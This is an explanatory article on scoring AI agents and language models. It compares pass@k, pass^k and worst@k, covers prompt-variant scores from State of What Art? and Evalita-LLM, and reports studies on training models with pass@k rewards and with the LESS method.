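### Repeated actions without supervision

All-must-succeed scores suit an agent that repeatedly does the same job, such as entering invoices or issuing refunds, with nobody checking the results. One success among many failures has little value there, and a single failure may be expensive.

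The requirement becomes hard to meet when the number of runs is large. If each run is safe with probability 0.999, then 1,000 independent runs are all safe with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one unsafe run. The same agent would get a safety score of 98% on a test with k = 20, which could make this risk look small.

To have a 95% chance of no unsafe run in 1,000, the agent must average at most about one unsafe run in 19,500. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 58,000 runs, none of them unsafe. For rare, serious failures, a pass^k score from a normal benchmark cannot replace limits on what the agent can do.

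The 63% figure also depends on every run having the same risk. Suppose the agent is always unsafe on one task in a thousand and never on the others. The average risk is the same, but if the agent repeats a randomly chosen task 1,000 times, the chance of any unsafe run is only 0.1%.

Pass^k measures repeated success on one task, but many agents handle a stream of different tasks. If an agent receives k tasks drawn independently at random, its chance of completing them all is its average success to the power k, which is never higher than pass^k. GPT-6 Astra's published pass^20 on Thinkingbox is 46.9%, but its average success is 58.3%, so its chance of completing 20 randomly chosen tasks in a row would be about one in 50,000. Pass^k helps a company decide which jobs it can automate, but estimating how often a whole day's work will go without an error requires the average.

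### The dispute over pass@k

Brooker, in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, argued in January 2026 that evaluators of agents should rarely use this metric and should justify it each time. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents. His main complaint is that pass@k is "exponentially forgiving". A 20-sided die that "passes" when it lands on one particular number has a pass@100 of 99.4%, although it passes only 5% of the time. (His figure of 45% for three rolls of an ordinary die should be 42%, which doesn't affect the argument.)

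He also thinks the score poorly matches how people use agents. Someone who needs ten attempts to get one good result won't be satisfied, and a job with several steps succeeds only if every step does. For such cases he prefers pass^k. He makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no person in the loop, where a linear increase in cost produces an exponential improvement in the success rate.

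Anthropic's guide is more neutral. It describes both scores as useful and recommends choosing by product, with pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistency. For coding, according to the guide, the success rate on the first try often matters most. The guide also uses pass@k as a diagnostic, since if a frontier model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task or its grader is probably broken.

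Those uses largely fit within Brooker's exception. Research on training offers a stronger defence of pass@k. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) treat it as a measure of the limits of a model's abilities. They argue that occasional successes matter because further training can build on them.

The way reinforcement learning works supports this. GRPO, a common training method, has the model generate a batch of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the batch average. If every answer fails, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a question only 2% of the time still has a 48% chance of at least one success in 32 answers. Pass@32 therefore estimates the share of questions for which a batch of 32 will contain a correct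 answer to reinforce, which average success doesn't measure. The same applies to a search program that tests many candidates.

Pass@k is weaker evidence of ability when lucky guesses are easy. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@8 of 90%. A model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which a check of only the final answer would count as a success. Anyone who uses pass@k as evidence of ability should compare it with the score for guessing and read some of the successful answers, especially on tasks solved only once.

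Brooker's objection is convincing for a headline score that is supposed to tell customers how well an agent works. It is much weaker for a paper about search or training, where nobody receives the failed attempts. The dispute is mostly about headline scores, and an evaluator who uses pass@k as one should at least report pass@1 beside it.

An evaluation can also change purpose as a model improves. Anthropic distinguishes tests of new abilities, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which check that the agent can still do what it did before and should stay near 100%. It recommends moving tasks from the first set to the second once the agent handles them well. Pass@k is more informative early, when most tasks have a low p, and pass^k is more informative later.

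### Matching the score to who chooses the prompt

*State of What Art?* (2024) makes a similar case for variants, arguing that the right way to combine results over several wordings depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The study tested 16 models, now long outdated, with well over a hundred checked paraphrases of the instructions for each of its main tasks. It proposes three scores:

- Maximum performance is the model's accuracy with its best wording. It suits a developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product.
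- Average performance is the mean over all wordings. The study recommends it to companies that publish results for a new model.
- The combined score is for products with many uses, where people can see or change the prompts. It multiplies maximum performance by "saturation", which is one minus the gap between the maximum and the average.

On a task that asks for rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b shared the highest maximum score, 0.74, but their average scores were only 0.17 and 0.15. A developer who found the right instruction could have used either model, but a user who typed an ordinary request would probably have got a bad answer.

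The maximum is the score of the single instruction that does best on the entire task set. It can be too high by chance when a developer tries many wordings, and *State of What Art?* advises checking the chosen wording on new examples.

Saturation has the same weakness as the ratio scores. A model that scores 2% with its best wording and 1% on average has a saturation of 0.99. Multiplying saturation by the best-wording score corrects this, giving a combined score of 0.02. For Falcon-Instruct-7b on the rhyming task, the combined score is 0.32.

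*Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, adopted all three scores. It also defines a minimum score for each prompt, taken across models. This minimum shows how badly a prompt can do and isn't a worst-case score for any model.

Neither benchmark proposes a score that requires success on every wording of each question. That score suits a service in which users write their own requests and must all get the same correct result, such as one that checks whether someone qualifies for a benefit. If the provider only wants to keep the total number of mistakes low, the average over realistic wordings is better.

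### What happens when a model trains for pass@k

Chen, Qin and colleagues turned pass@k into a training reward. The model writes 32 answers to a question, and the method considers every possible set of, for example, eight answers. A set earns the reward if it contains a correct answer, and every answer in the set shares the credit. The method therefore penalizes wrong answers less than usual when they are in a set with a correct one.

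This shifts training towards harder questions. In ordinary training, the updates are largest in total when 16 of the 32 answers are correct. Under the formula for sets of eight, they peak at about four correct answers. The paper puts the peak at 25% accuracy, which fits sets of four. When half the answers are correct, almost every set contains a correct answer, so there is little left to learn.

The table shows results for two language models on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, and for a vision model on two sets of picture questions. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@k in percent. The models are from 2024 and 2025.

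| Model | Before | pass@1 training | pass@k training | pass@k, then pass@1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

The smallest model gained on both scores, and it gained more when ordinary training followed. Much of that last improvement came from puzzles about codes, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The 32B model reached 95.8% on those puzzles with pass@1 training alone. The extra stage of training may also explain some of the gain.

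In experiments by Chen, Qin and colleagues, training for pass@k left the 32B and Seed models each 0.7 points lower on pass@1 than training for pass@1 did. They conclude that pass@k training does not harm pass@1, which is true compared with the untrained models.

They also found that the benefit didn't come simply from rewarding some wrong answers. When they flipped the reward at random for 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers, both scores fell, and more flipping lowered them further.

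Barakat and colleagues found a clearer conflict when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others. Over 500 training steps, the five-run average rose from 83.8% to 85.5% for pass@8 but fell from 70.1% to 67.7% for pass@1.

Training for pass@8 can lower pass@1, even though both scores rise with p on any single task. This happens because all tasks share the same model weights, so an update that helps with one task can hurt another. Barakat and colleagues call this prompt interference. Pass@8 training gives priority to tasks that the model rarely solves. If the updates for those tasks lower p on tasks that it usually solves, the loss barely affects pass@8 but lowers pass@1.

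To test the explanation, they measured the cosine between the directions in which training on each score would move the weights. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative cosine means that a small step to improve one score makes the other worse. The cosine started at +0.03, was negative after 125 training steps and ended at −0.25.

The two studies may differ because their models had different success rates before training. The 7B puzzle model solved under 5% of tasks, so it had few successes to lose, while the mathematics model already solved 70%. Hard tasks don't always interfere with easy ones, though, and Barakat and colleagues suggest checking for interference before training and being cautious about large k.

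### Raising the worst of k answers

There is less evidence about training and worst-case scores. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports worst@k, the lowest score among k answers to a question, averaged over questions. Worst@k is the same as pass^k when answers are marked only right or wrong.

Their method, LESS, modifies GRPO. It finds stretches of text in which the model is confident about each next token, because these often contain steps that the model reuses across answers. Training reinforces stretches that appear only in correct answers and discourages those that appear only in wrong ones. Stretches that appear in both have no effect. The table compares ordinary GRPO with LESS, in percent.

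| Model | Average over six benchmarks | worst@8 | worst@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.8 → 41.1 | 10.8 → 18.2 | 6.8 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.9 → 47.7 | 20.6 → 24.3 | 13.4 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 → 42.9 | 12.9 → 13.4 | 10.3 → 11.1 |

For the two mathematics models, worst@32 improved much more than average accuracy. The general-purpose model's average accuracy rose about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, but its worst@32 rose by less than a point, so raising the average doesn't reliably raise the worst-case score. The evaluation used a temperature of 0.1, at which repeated answers vary little, so the worst-case scores would probably be lower at 1.0, the temperature used in training.

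LESS never used worst@k as a reward, so these results don't show what would happen if a model were trained on it directly. Such training would probably be difficult early on, because if a set of eight answers were rewarded only when all eight were correct, a model would get the reward on just 0.4% of sets for a task with p = 0.5. Most of the learning would come from tasks that the model already solves nearly every time, so this reward would suit a final stage of training better than teaching new tasks.
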